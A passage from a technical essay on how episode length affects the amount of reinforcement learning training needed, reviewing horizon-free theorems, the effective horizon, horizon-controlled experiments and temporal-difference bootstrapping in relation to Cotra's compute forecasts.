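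Reuse works well because the game follows the same rules at every step. A million-step episode in a ten-state game visits each state 100,000 times on average, so the learner gets a lot of information about the rules even if it gets only one reward.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm would take too long to run in practice. Zhang and colleagues found a fast one that needs SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, again multiplied by powers of log H. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of any action it has rarely tried. Following these optimistic estimates either earns a high reward or shows that an estimate was too high. The bonus depends on how much the later reward varies, and because the total reward cannot exceed 1, that variation has a limit that does not grow with the number of steps.

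Li and colleagues removed the logarithm by comparing whole trajectories, the sequences of states in complete episodes, instead of adding up errors step by step. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5. After trying it 10,000 times, a learner might estimate the probabilities as 0.505 and 0.495. For a trajectory that goes each way 5,000 times, the first error alone would make the estimated probability about 4 × 10²¹ times too high. But the two estimates must add up to 1, so the second is too low by the same amount, which brings the trajectory's estimated probability to about 0.61 times its true probability. With H tries and a trajectory of H steps, a typical error would make the ratio of estimated to true probability about the same for any large H, and more data would bring that ratio closer to 1.

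The learner must also reach every state that matters. Li and colleagues showed that it can do this with stationary policies, in which the action depends only on the current state and not on how many steps have passed. With S states and A actions, there are A^S such policies however long the episode is. Ten states and two actions, for example, give 1,024. Because the learner tries them all, the bound is exponential in the number of states. It is (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵, where O(S) means at most a fixed multiple of S.

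In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022), Zhang, Ji and Du reduced this to S⁹A³/ε² episodes, still with no dependence on H, using a polynomial-time algorithm. Part of the logarithm in their 2020 bound came from how many times the learner's count of visits to a state could double. In the new algorithm, the learner first goes to each hard-to-reach state and gathers as many observations there as it can. After that, the number of further doublings no longer depends on H.

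Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved a bound of SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε, whose main term now matches that of the contextual bandit. They used the fact that the best achievable reward can only fall as time runs out. If the values in a ten-state game are rounded down to the nearest hundredth, the list of ten values can change at most 1,000 times, even over a million steps. With a refined version of this rounding, they could check a limited number of cases in the proof instead of one for every step.

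The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column uses ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, with O(S) set to S.

| Result | Episodes | Growth with H | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture, since refuted | SAH/ε² | proportional | 2,000 × H |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic | 1.6 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic | 4,000 |
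| Li and colleagues, 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | none | about 10¹⁸ |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | none | 800 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | none | 8 billion |
| Minimum for any algorithm | SA/ε² | none | 2,000 |

These guarantees hold for the hardest game of a given size, so a learner may need far fewer episodes in practice. For small games, the 2020 bound with logarithmic growth is by far the lowest. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles log H, so removing the logarithm matters more for theory than for the number of episodes needed. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the S⁸A³ term is necessary.

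### What the theorems assume

The theorems give the number of episodes needed, and each episode still takes H steps to run. Li and colleagues count an episode in full even if the learner stops early, and they note that any algorithm needs on the order of H steps of experience. If the number of episodes stays the same, total experience grows in proportion to H, as it does in Cotra's formula. The theorems therefore weaken the case for assuming that a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as much experience, but they give no reason to assume it needs less than ten times as much.

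The rules of the game also have to stay the same throughout. If they change from step to step, the learner has H tables to learn instead of one, and Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that the number of episodes needed must then grow with H. It grows in proportion to H, as Jiang and Agarwal expected. A year-long business project may be closer to this case, since customers and competitors change during the year. The description of each situation could include the state of the market, but the game would then have many more states.

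Most realistic tasks have far too many states for a bound proportional to S, the number of states, to be useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number for the board game Go at about 10¹⁷⁰. The survey describes a planning method called sparse sampling that doesn't depend on S but requires a simulator. It needs on the order of (A/ε)^L simulator calls, where A is the number of actions and L is how many steps ahead it plans. With two actions and an ε of 0.1, planning ten steps ahead takes about 10 trillion calls.

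The cap on total reward also matters, because it makes ε a fraction of the largest possible total. Suppose the reward for each step is at most 1/H, and the learner may lose no more than one step's maximum reward over the whole episode. Then ε is 1/H, and SA/ε² becomes SAH². If longer tasks also require higher relative accuracy, they take more episodes to learn even when all the other conditions hold.

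### The combination lock

A combination lock shows how much harder a task can become as it gets longer. At each of H steps, the learner chooses between two buttons, one of which is correct. It gets a reward of 1 at the end only if every press was right. Random pressing succeeds with probability 2^(−H), so it takes an average of 1,024 episodes to open a ten-step lock and about a billion to open a thirty-step lock.

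If the lock gave a small reward for each correct press, every failed attempt would reveal the right button for at least one more step, so the learner would open the thirty-step lock within 31 episodes.

The lock is consistent with the theorems, which hold the number of states constant while H grows. A longer lock has more positions, and so more states, which raises the bounds. Treating all positions as one state would not help, because the correct button, and therefore the rules, would then change from step to step.

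The exponential growth comes from poor exploration, not from the extra states. The random learner presses buttons at random, whereas the algorithms in the theorems keep track of what they have tried. A learner that can see which position it has reached and whether it has ruined the attempt opens the thirty-step lock within 31 episodes without any intermediate reward, because seeing its position gives it as much information as a reward would. At position 7, for example, it can try one button, and if that fails, start a new episode, repeat the six presses that worked and try the other.

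A careful search fails if the learner cannot tell a right press from a wrong one. In a research project, for example, a wrong turn may look like progress for months. If every sequence of presses leads to a different state and nothing marks the good ones, S is around 2^H. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that for any algorithm there is some game of this kind in which it must try about half of all possible sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one.

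Less feedback does not always hurt learning this much. Most of the theory assumes the learner sees the reward for each state and action. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) tested an algorithm that gets much less information. On a problem of choosing a few items from a series of offers, the algorithm did about as well as a standard one with full feedback.

### How far ahead a learner has to look

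Common deep reinforcement learning algorithms explore largely at random, yet they solve many games with long episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead a learner has to search exhaustively if it judges the resulting positions by playing randomly to the end. This quantity is different from Cotra's effective horizon length.

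They define it with a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step of the game, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it plays at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times to average out luck. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average, and moves on to the next step. The total experience is

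H² × A^k × m = H² × A^(k + log_A m)

steps. The effective horizon is the lowest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Worst-case experience grows as A^H, so the saving is large when the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

The original combination lock still needs the full number of attempts, because random play almost never reaches the reward. The result is different if the lock gives one point for every correct press before the first mistake, even if the player sees the total only at the end. Random play then scores almost 2 points on average after a correct first press and nothing after a wrong one, so a few attempts are enough to tell the buttons apart, even in a very long lock. The effective horizon barely changes with the lock's length and is the same as if the points arrived immediately. A long delay adds little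 to the number of attempts in this example because the final score reflects partial success.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 short games without randomness, made from Atari games, levels of the Procgen video-game benchmark and small grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. They listed every state of every game, tens of millions in some cases, to calculate the best policy exactly. In about two-thirds of the games, a learner could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would work best if all later actions were random.

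They then trained two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each game. PPO found the best policy in 95 games and DQN in 117. Each correlation in the table measures how closely the ranking of games by a bound matches their ranking by the algorithm's actual training time, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error for PPO |
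|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 0.15 | 70 billion times |
| Bound that ignores rewards beyond a fixed window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 times |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times |
| The other algorithm's training time | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 times |

The effective horizon predicted how the games would rank for each algorithm about as well as the other algorithm's results did. It predicted whether each algorithm would succeed with 86% accuracy. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved the game in under 1.5 million steps, although the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵.

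The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting the effect of adding intermediate rewards. Across 77 modified grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The bound with a fixed window reached 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon is also hard to use for forecasting, because calculating it exactly requires a complete table of the game, and no such table exists for a task like running a company.

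### From tables to neural networks

The algorithms in the tabular theorems count how often they have tried each action in each state. A neural network can't rely on such counts when states almost never repeat. It has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, which these theorems do not cover. Beyond the tabular setting, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) shows that simple methods can learn from recorded data with no dependence on the horizon when there is a finite set of candidate models of the environment. The thesis also cites a horizon-free analysis of behaviour cloning.

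The effective horizon applies more widely. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended it to games with chance and to learners that generalize in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They added randomness to the same 155 games by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, trains a neural network to predict the results, and then looks at most five steps ahead. It solved 69 games, against 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. SQIRL solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

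This is good evidence that the solvable games in the collection mostly need little look-ahead. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because existing algorithms can make progress on them, so these games may not represent longer tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues found similar results in full-length Atari games, though those still give frequent points. SQIRL beat both standard algorithms in three of the six Atari games and lost to both in two.

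The theory also suggests why a good starting policy matters. A language model that has already learned from human text does not press buttons at random. If it chose correctly 90% of the time at each step of the thirty-step lock, it would open the lock about once in 24 attempts, compared with once in a billion for a random learner. On a hundred-step lock, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts.

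## Experiments that change only the horizon

A few experiments keep the task the same and change only the horizon, which shows how the horizon affects how much training a neural network needs. Comparing ordinary tasks doesn't isolate this effect, because long tasks differ from short ones in many other ways, and theorems about small games don't establish it for neural networks.

### A digit task with an adjustable horizon

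Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks to label handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. At each step the network sees a random digit, chooses a label, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next digit does not depend on the label chosen, so the true feedback horizon is one step.

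The researchers then made the algorithm behave as if rewards might arrive late. Each reward counted towards every earlier label as well as the latest one, with less weight the further back the label was. A number h controlled how quickly the weight faded, through the discount factor:

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

When h is 1, γ is 0 and each label gets credit only for its own reward. When h is 256, γ is about 0.992, which gives a discount horizon of about 128 steps. Each label then also gets credit or blame for many later digits that it could not have affected. Hilton and colleagues tried ten values of h from 1 to 256, with networks from 1/64 to 8 times a default size, and trained each network for about 34 million steps.

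The credit for one label is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the label's own reward and the others belong to later digits. The algorithm subtracts the total it expects, which removes the average of the later rewards but leaves their random ups and downs. Because the digits are independent, the variances of the later terms simply add up:

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × V = ¼(h + 1/h − 2) × V

V is the variance of a single reward. The later digits add no noise when h is 1, about 3.5V when h is 16 and 63.5V when h is 256. Once h is large, doubling it roughly doubles the noise.

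The updates also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with h, since every batch contains different digits and different guesses. The total variance is therefore a fixed part plus a part that grows almost in proportion to h. A learner can cancel out extra variance by averaging over proportionally more samples, so the number of samples it needs should follow a straight line with an intercept:

samples = a + b × h

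To test this, Hilton and colleagues counted the steps each network needed to reach a 1% error rate. The counts closely followed straight lines, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the counts fell as h rose, which the researchers attributed to poorly tuned training settings.

The intercept makes a large difference to a forecast. The table compares the line with a forecast that multiplies the line's value at a horizon of 1 by h. The numbers are invented, with a = 1,000,000 and b = 10,000.

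| Horizon h | Samples, straight line with intercept | Samples, simple proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 10.1 million |
| 100 | 2 million | 101 million |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 1.01 billion |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 10.1 billion |

Simple multiplication overestimates the training required about 50-fold at a horizon of 100 and 100-fold at a horizon of 10,000. Between 1,000 and 10,000, however, the line rises about ninefold, which is close to proportional. If real tasks behaved like this, Cotra's formula would be roughly right for comparing two long horizons but would overestimate the increase from a short horizon to a long one. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part is small enough to ignore in any realistic task.

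The line also rises more slowly than expected from the argument from noise, under which a task ten times as long could need up to a hundred times as much training. The digit learner has to average out more noise at longer horizons, but it still gets a reward at every step instead of waiting through a longer episode for one.

### From digits to Dota 2

Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on three Procgen games and a one-on-one version of Dota 2. For each task, they estimated the model size that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. The best size grew as a power of compute, with similar exponents for Dota 2 (about 0.76) and the one-step digit task (about 0.80). But a model of the same size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task to use compute efficiently. They cite a factor of about 20 between models that generate small images and models that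 generate text.

They suggest that a longer horizon could explain much of the gap, but the digit experiment gives only limited support for this. According to their fitted curves, raising h from 1 to 256 multiplies the efficient amount of compute for a million-parameter network by only about five. They warn against relying on exact constants, partly because the larger networks had not trained for long enough at the longest horizons. Even so, either a longer horizon increases the compute needed much more in Dota 2 than in the digit task, or other differences, such as having to outwit an opponent, account for most of the 2,000-fold gap.

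The exponent could matter to a forecast as much as the horizon does. Across all the tasks it ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, which corresponds to values of Cotra's α from 1.5 down to 0.25. Making a model a million times larger would multiply the number of samples it needs by a billion if α is 1.5, and by about 30 if α is 0.25. Hilton and colleagues consider their measurements inconclusive, and say that careful tuning might give an exponent of about 0.5 for every task.

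The digit task also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The learner never has to discover a useful sequence of actions, because even a random guess is right one time in ten. Its actions have no later consequences, so the experiment measures how much harder learning becomes when the learner takes irrelevant rewards into account, not when it has to wait for a relevant one. In a real task, a learner might also move on to skills with slower feedback as it improves, which would lengthen the horizon during training.

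### Longer puzzles with the same rules

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on language-model agents in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They built tasks that follow the same decision rules and need the same kind of reasoning, but differ in how many actions a solution takes. The paper's lay summary lists Sudoku, the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. In Sudoku, the researchers could lengthen the task by leaving more cells empty. According to labindex's short entry on the study, *horizon length*, the main model was the open model Qwen3-1.7B, with further checks on a 4-billion-parameter model, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

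Lengthening the task alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents improved steadily on short puzzles, but their performance collapsed during training on longer ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment.

Exploration gets harder because small error rates compound. The table shows how often an agent would fill every cell correctly if each move had the same independent chance of being right.

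| Accuracy per move | 20 cells | 30 cells | 45 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| 99% | 82% | 74% | 64% |

Going from 20 cells to 45 cuts the number of successes by a factor of about 14 at 90% accuracy, but by less than a quarter at 99%.

Kim and colleagues found that shortening the horizon made training more stable and improved final performance. One method let the agent combine several moves into one action, such as filling three cells at once. According to WisPaper, this worked better when the agent chose how many moves to combine than when the number was fixed. The other method divided the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three box, and rewarded each. An agent that fills each cell correctly 90% of the time would complete a box with five empty cells 59% of the time, so it would get useful rewards long before it could finish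 a whole puzzle.

The benefit of bundling is less obvious. If an agent makes independent errors on 3% of cells, it has a 25% chance of filling 45 cells correctly whether it takes 45 actions or 15. Bundling must therefore help in some other way, perhaps because the agent makes fewer errors when it plans several moves together, or because it has fewer turns to keep track of. According to the labindex entry, training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again, which strengthens the case that the horizon itself was responsible.

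The training algorithm also affects how much a long horizon hurts. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained agents on Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, with only a pass or fail at the end. The agent trained with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem, took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while the one trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the shortest solution.

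### Transfer to longer tasks

Agents trained with a shortened horizon also did better on puzzles longer than any they had practised, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on Sudoku grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve grids with 45. This is probably because stable training raised the accuracy of each move. As the table shows, an agent that gets 99% of its moves right loses little when the puzzle grows from 30 empty cells to 45.

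This supports the view that models need little training at full length, but only over a modest range. The longest test puzzle was one and a half times as long as the longest training puzzle, whereas a month of continuous work is about 700 times as long as an hour. WisPaper also reports that the agents struggled with puzzles that needed an unfamiliar solving technique.

Skills learned on short tasks can fail to transfer to longer ones, even when the longer tasks need no new skill. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to process data tables in 4, 8 or 16 steps. At each step the model had to choose between two suggested operations and write the command for the right one. After being trained to copy correct actions from four-step tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed all 20 four-step tests, 5 of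 20 eight-step tests and none of 20 sixteen-step tests.

Compounding errors explained only part of the failures. In the sixteen-step tasks, the model got only about half of the steps after the fourth right, roughly the rate of guessing between the two options, even when the researchers put it back on the correct path before every step. The tables from earlier steps seem to have interfered with its choices. When the researchers hid the contents of tables that the next step did not use, the same model completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks without further training.

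Hiding the tables also gave the model a clue about which one to use, so Nie and colleagues repeated the test with an explicit hint in both versions. The model completed 19 of 20 tasks with the other tables hidden and 7 of 20 with everything visible. Lengthening the input alone had little effect. Adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step tasks reduced successes only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

Because these models learned by copying correct actions, the experiment does not test exploration or credit assignment. It does show that a longer task can change what a model sees as well as how many decisions it makes. A longer Sudoku game may also give an agent more past moves to read, so even a careful experiment may change more than the number of decisions.

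### Predicting large runs from small ones

A forecaster who uses the straight line from the digit task has to assume that similar patterns hold in other environments. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how well small training runs predict large ones in Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter, and Craftax, a game in which the player explores and fights through a series of levels. They fitted trends to runs of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP and checked them on runs up to 100 times larger.

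Game scores extrapolated poorly because points do not rise smoothly with skill. The researchers therefore compared every pair of trained programs on the same levels and calculated Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. At 1e19 FLOP, the ratings were about 80 points below the prediction in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in win rate. The Craftax program scored 54.0%, against a previous best of 20.6%, after playing 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

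The trend in Craftax was less regular at small scales. The larger of two models was ahead at 1e14 FLOP, behind at 3e14 and ahead again at 1e15. Zheng and colleagues think this is because the models first learned to fight and then learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more. Entering the first dungeon required no fighting, so the models stopped fighting as they learned to enter it. Replacing one skill with another doesn't need extra capacity, and the smaller model could train on more of the game for the same compute.

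On this basis, Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. One irregularity in one game with one algorithm is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since their trends predicted the larger runs fairly well. But other tasks could also let a learner abandon one rewarded skill for another, and a forecaster could not rule this out in advance for a task like running a company. The study kept the discount factor at 0.999 in both games, so it does not show how the trends would change with the horizon.

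### Which costs grow steadily and which grow suddenly

The learner in the digit experiment already gets useful rewards, and the steady amount of training it needs goes to separating an action's effect from noise. The training needed to find the first rewards can grow much faster. Suppose a learner makes 100 attempts before each update, gets each step right 90% of the time and earns a reward only if every step is right. It will succeed about 35 times on a ten-step task, 12 times on a twenty-step task and once on a 44-step task. On much longer tasks, most updates will contain no successes to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves for a simplified model of such tasks that the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with the horizon, unless training starts with shorter tasks.

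The point at which the sudden rise begins depends on both the learner and the task. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, its success rate falls to 1 in 100 at about 44 steps. With 99% accuracy per step, that happens at about 460 steps, and with 99.9%, at about 4,600. A task that is out of reach for one model may therefore be only slightly harder than a shorter task for a more accurate model.

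Training collapse is harder to include in a forecast because more compute may not fix it. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* reports a related problem in learning from recorded data, where many algorithms stopped improving well below the best possible performance, even with datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Cotra's formula assumes that enough samples will eventually train the model at any horizon. If a method collapses or stops improving, the forecast depends on when researchers will find a better one, and forecasters can't account for that by raising the compute estimate.

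## Learning from value estimates before the outcome is known

A learner has to learn a value function before it can use one to judge its actions early. The simplest way is to finish many episodes and average the returns that followed each situation, but this brings back the long wait and the noise. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in general form in 1988, improves each estimate by comparing it with the next one.

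### Updating one estimate from the next

After each step, the learner makes a small correction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated return from the situation the learner has just left, r is the reward it received, and V(s′) is the estimate for the new situation. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. The temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), resembles a signal that neuroscientists have found in dopamine neurons. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo methods instead make the correction after the episode ends, replacing r + γV(s′) with the actual return.

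Sutton illustrated the difference with a game in which a player reaches an unfamiliar position, then a familiar one from which players lose nine times in ten, but happens to win. A Monte Carlo learner raises its estimate of the unfamiliar position because the game ended in a win. A temporal-difference learner gives it a low estimate because it led to a bad position, and the low estimate is probably the better one.

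Bootstrapping is slower than Monte Carlo learning when the task involves no chance. Suppose a task always passes through five states, A to E, and pays a reward of 1 after E. Without discounting, the true value of every state is 1. Every estimate starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5. A Monte Carlo learner moves all five estimates towards 1 after each episode, while a bootstrapping learner passes the reward back by one more state with each episode.

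| Episodes | A | B | C | D | E | Every state, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The estimate for A passes 0.9 after 4 episodes with Monte Carlo returns and after 14 with bootstrapping. The gap grows with the length of the chain. With 100 states and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the first state gets halfway to its true value after about 7 episodes with Monte Carlo returns and about 1,000 with bootstrapping.

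However, the bootstrapping learner can store one episode and replay it many times instead of collecting 1,000 new ones. The slow spread of information then requires extra updates but no extra experience, which is worthwhile when the task takes months and an update takes milliseconds.

### Settings between the two

A learner can also wait for n steps before it bootstraps. Its target is then

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

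where sₙ is the situation n steps later. With n at 3, the first episode of the chain would raise C, D and E to 0.5 and leave A and B at 0.

Sutton's TD(λ) averages the n-step targets for every n, giving each a weight of (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step bootstrapping, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. With λ = 0.9, the first episode would raise the five estimates to about 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.45 and 0.50.

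Generalised advantage estimation applies the same blend to actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the learner would do on average in that situation. The method estimates it as

δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

where δ₁ is the temporal-difference error just after the action and the later δs are the errors that follow. With no discounting and λ at 0.95, an error 20 steps later still counts for 36% of its full size, and one 100 steps later for about 0.6%. Trainers often use this estimate with PPO, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues tested on short games.

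The choice of n or λ is a trade between noise and bias. A Monte Carlo return is correct on average but includes all the luck in the rest of the episode. A bootstrapped target includes only the luck of a few steps, but it inherits any error in the estimate it copies. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *Bias-Variance Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put this trade into a formula. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, their limit on the error after a round of n-step updates is

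(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × sampling error + γⁿ × old error

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. With γ at 0.99, a one-step update keeps 99% of the old error and multiplies the sampling error by 1, while a hundred-step update keeps only 37% of the old error but multiplies the sampling error by about 63. A learner should therefore look many steps ahead while its estimates are poor and fewer steps ahead once they are good.

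### When bootstrapping saves data

In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) worked out how much data bootstrapping saves. In their main example, a company wants to know which of 100 web pages sells the most. Visitors who click on any page reach the same checkout, where a few of them buy. A Monte Carlo learner estimates each page's value from that page's sales alone. A bootstrapping learner multiplies the page's click rate by the sale rate at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 pages.

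Suppose each page gets 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 5% of those who click buy, so the true sale rate is 0.5%. The Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, almost half the true rate. The bootstrapped estimate has a standard error of about 0.05 points. The Monte Carlo learner would need about 18 times as many visitors to match it.

How much data bootstrapping saves depends on how often different paths lead to the same situations. For a given starting point, Cheikhi and Russo calculate what fraction of all visits to each later situation came from that starting point. They prove that, with enough data, the average of these fractions equals the mean squared error of bootstrapping divided by that of Monte Carlo. The average gives more weight to situations that are common and have unpredictable consequences. If five equally common starting points lead to the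 same later situations, each fraction is about a fifth, and bootstrapping needs about a fifth as many episodes as Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

They found savings of this size in a simulation with five possible situations at each of about 120 steps. After 2,000 episodes, the mean squared error with bootstrapping was about 5 times smaller than with Monte Carlo for a starting point's value, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting points. With bootstrapping, once two paths reach the same situation, the learner uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels out of the difference. The Monte Carlo error in the difference grew in proportion to the length of the task, while the bootstrapping error stayed the same.

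This directly answers part of the argument from noise. To choose between two actions, a learner needs only the difference in their values. If the actions' consequences soon converge, the learner has little to learn from the rest of the episode, however long the task is.

The saving disappears if the paths stay separate. In a second simulation with 20-step episodes, Cheikhi and Russo made the paths meet later, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the paths met only at the end. Two strategies for a company might leave it with different staff, products and customers for years, so data about one would be of little help in evaluating the other. Describing each situation in detail can have the same effect. If the learner records which web page each visitor came from, it treats the checkout as 100 separate situations and cannot combine their data.

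Leaving out that detail can be a mistake, though. If one page misled its visitors and only 1% of those who clicked bought something, the bootstrapping learner would still use the average rate of almost 5%. It would estimate the page's sales at about five times their real level, and more data would not correct the error.

### When errors build up

The 2019 paper *RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, argues that temporal-difference learning corrects its errors extremely slowly when rewards arrive late. In the chain, the reward first affects the estimate for A in the fifth episode, and by then five multiplications by the learning rate have reduced its effect to 0.03. In a 100-state chain with a learning rate of 0.1, the first change to the estimate for the starting state would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

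RUDDER trains a network on complete episodes to predict the final return from what has happened so far. When the prediction jumps, the method rewards the learner at that step instead of at the end. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, it learned much faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than TD(λ). It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly in games with long delays. Training the network still requires full episodes, so the method saves episodes only if the network can identify the important steps from fewer episodes than the learner would otherwise need.

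Neural networks add another problem, because each estimate they learn is slightly wrong. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, researchers at Berkeley and Princeton used a version of the combination lock to measure how these errors accumulate. A correct press moves the learner forward one position, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. The researchers supplied recorded data that covered every position evenly, so the learner did not have to explore.

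One experiment compared one-step bootstrapping with 64-step bootstrapping on locks of 256 to 4,096 positions. On the longest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 estimates with one-step updates and 64 with 64-step updates. The one-step learner's success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Its consecutive estimates were about as consistent with each other as the 64-step learner's, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

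The researchers then tested whether more data would solve the problem on four simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot arm had to arrange eight cubes or solve a puzzle by pressing 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to cross a large maze. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion recorded steps. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and success rates often levelled off far below 100%. The same methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so a general flaw in the data or the methods probably doesn't explain the failures.

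In the table, the one-step and n-step columns show the same algorithm with the same network size. The n-step version looks 50 steps ahead in the cube and maze tasks and 25 in the puzzles.

| Task | Recorded steps | One-step | n-step | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 21% | 16% |
| 20-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% | 98% |
| 24-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16% | 36% | 71% | 72% |
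| Humanoid maze | 100 million | 36% | 91% | 53% | 68% |

The researchers' own method, SHARSA, uses a network trained to imitate the recorded data to propose 32 subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead. A value function trained with n-step updates selects the best subgoal, and a second network, trained to imitate recorded actions, chooses the actions to reach it. Double SHARSA also uses a value function to choose among possible actions.

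On the 20-button puzzle, SHARSA solved 95% of attempts with 10 million recorded steps, while the one-step method solved 16% with 1 billion. SHARSA therefore reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100, but the exact factor is unknown because the one-step method never matched SHARSA's success rate. With only 1 million steps, the one-step method solved 17% of attempts, while the n-step method and SHARSA solved none. This reversal may partly reflect tuning, since the researchers chose each method's settings on the largest datasets.

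Better value estimates cannot explain every gain. In the cube task, n-step updates alone never succeeded, while a method that imitated subgoals and actions without a value function succeeded 27% of the time, more often than SHARSA. SHARSA's success rate on that task also fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with 1 billion. The lock therefore provides better evidence than the robot tasks do that long chains of estimates cause the problem.

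The researchers also tried networks of up to 591 million parameters, larger batches and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked as well overall as looking further ahead. One-step bootstrapping may therefore never perform well on long tasks at any affordable scale. Cotra's formula doesn't account for this possibility.

### Reducing the number of updates in the chain

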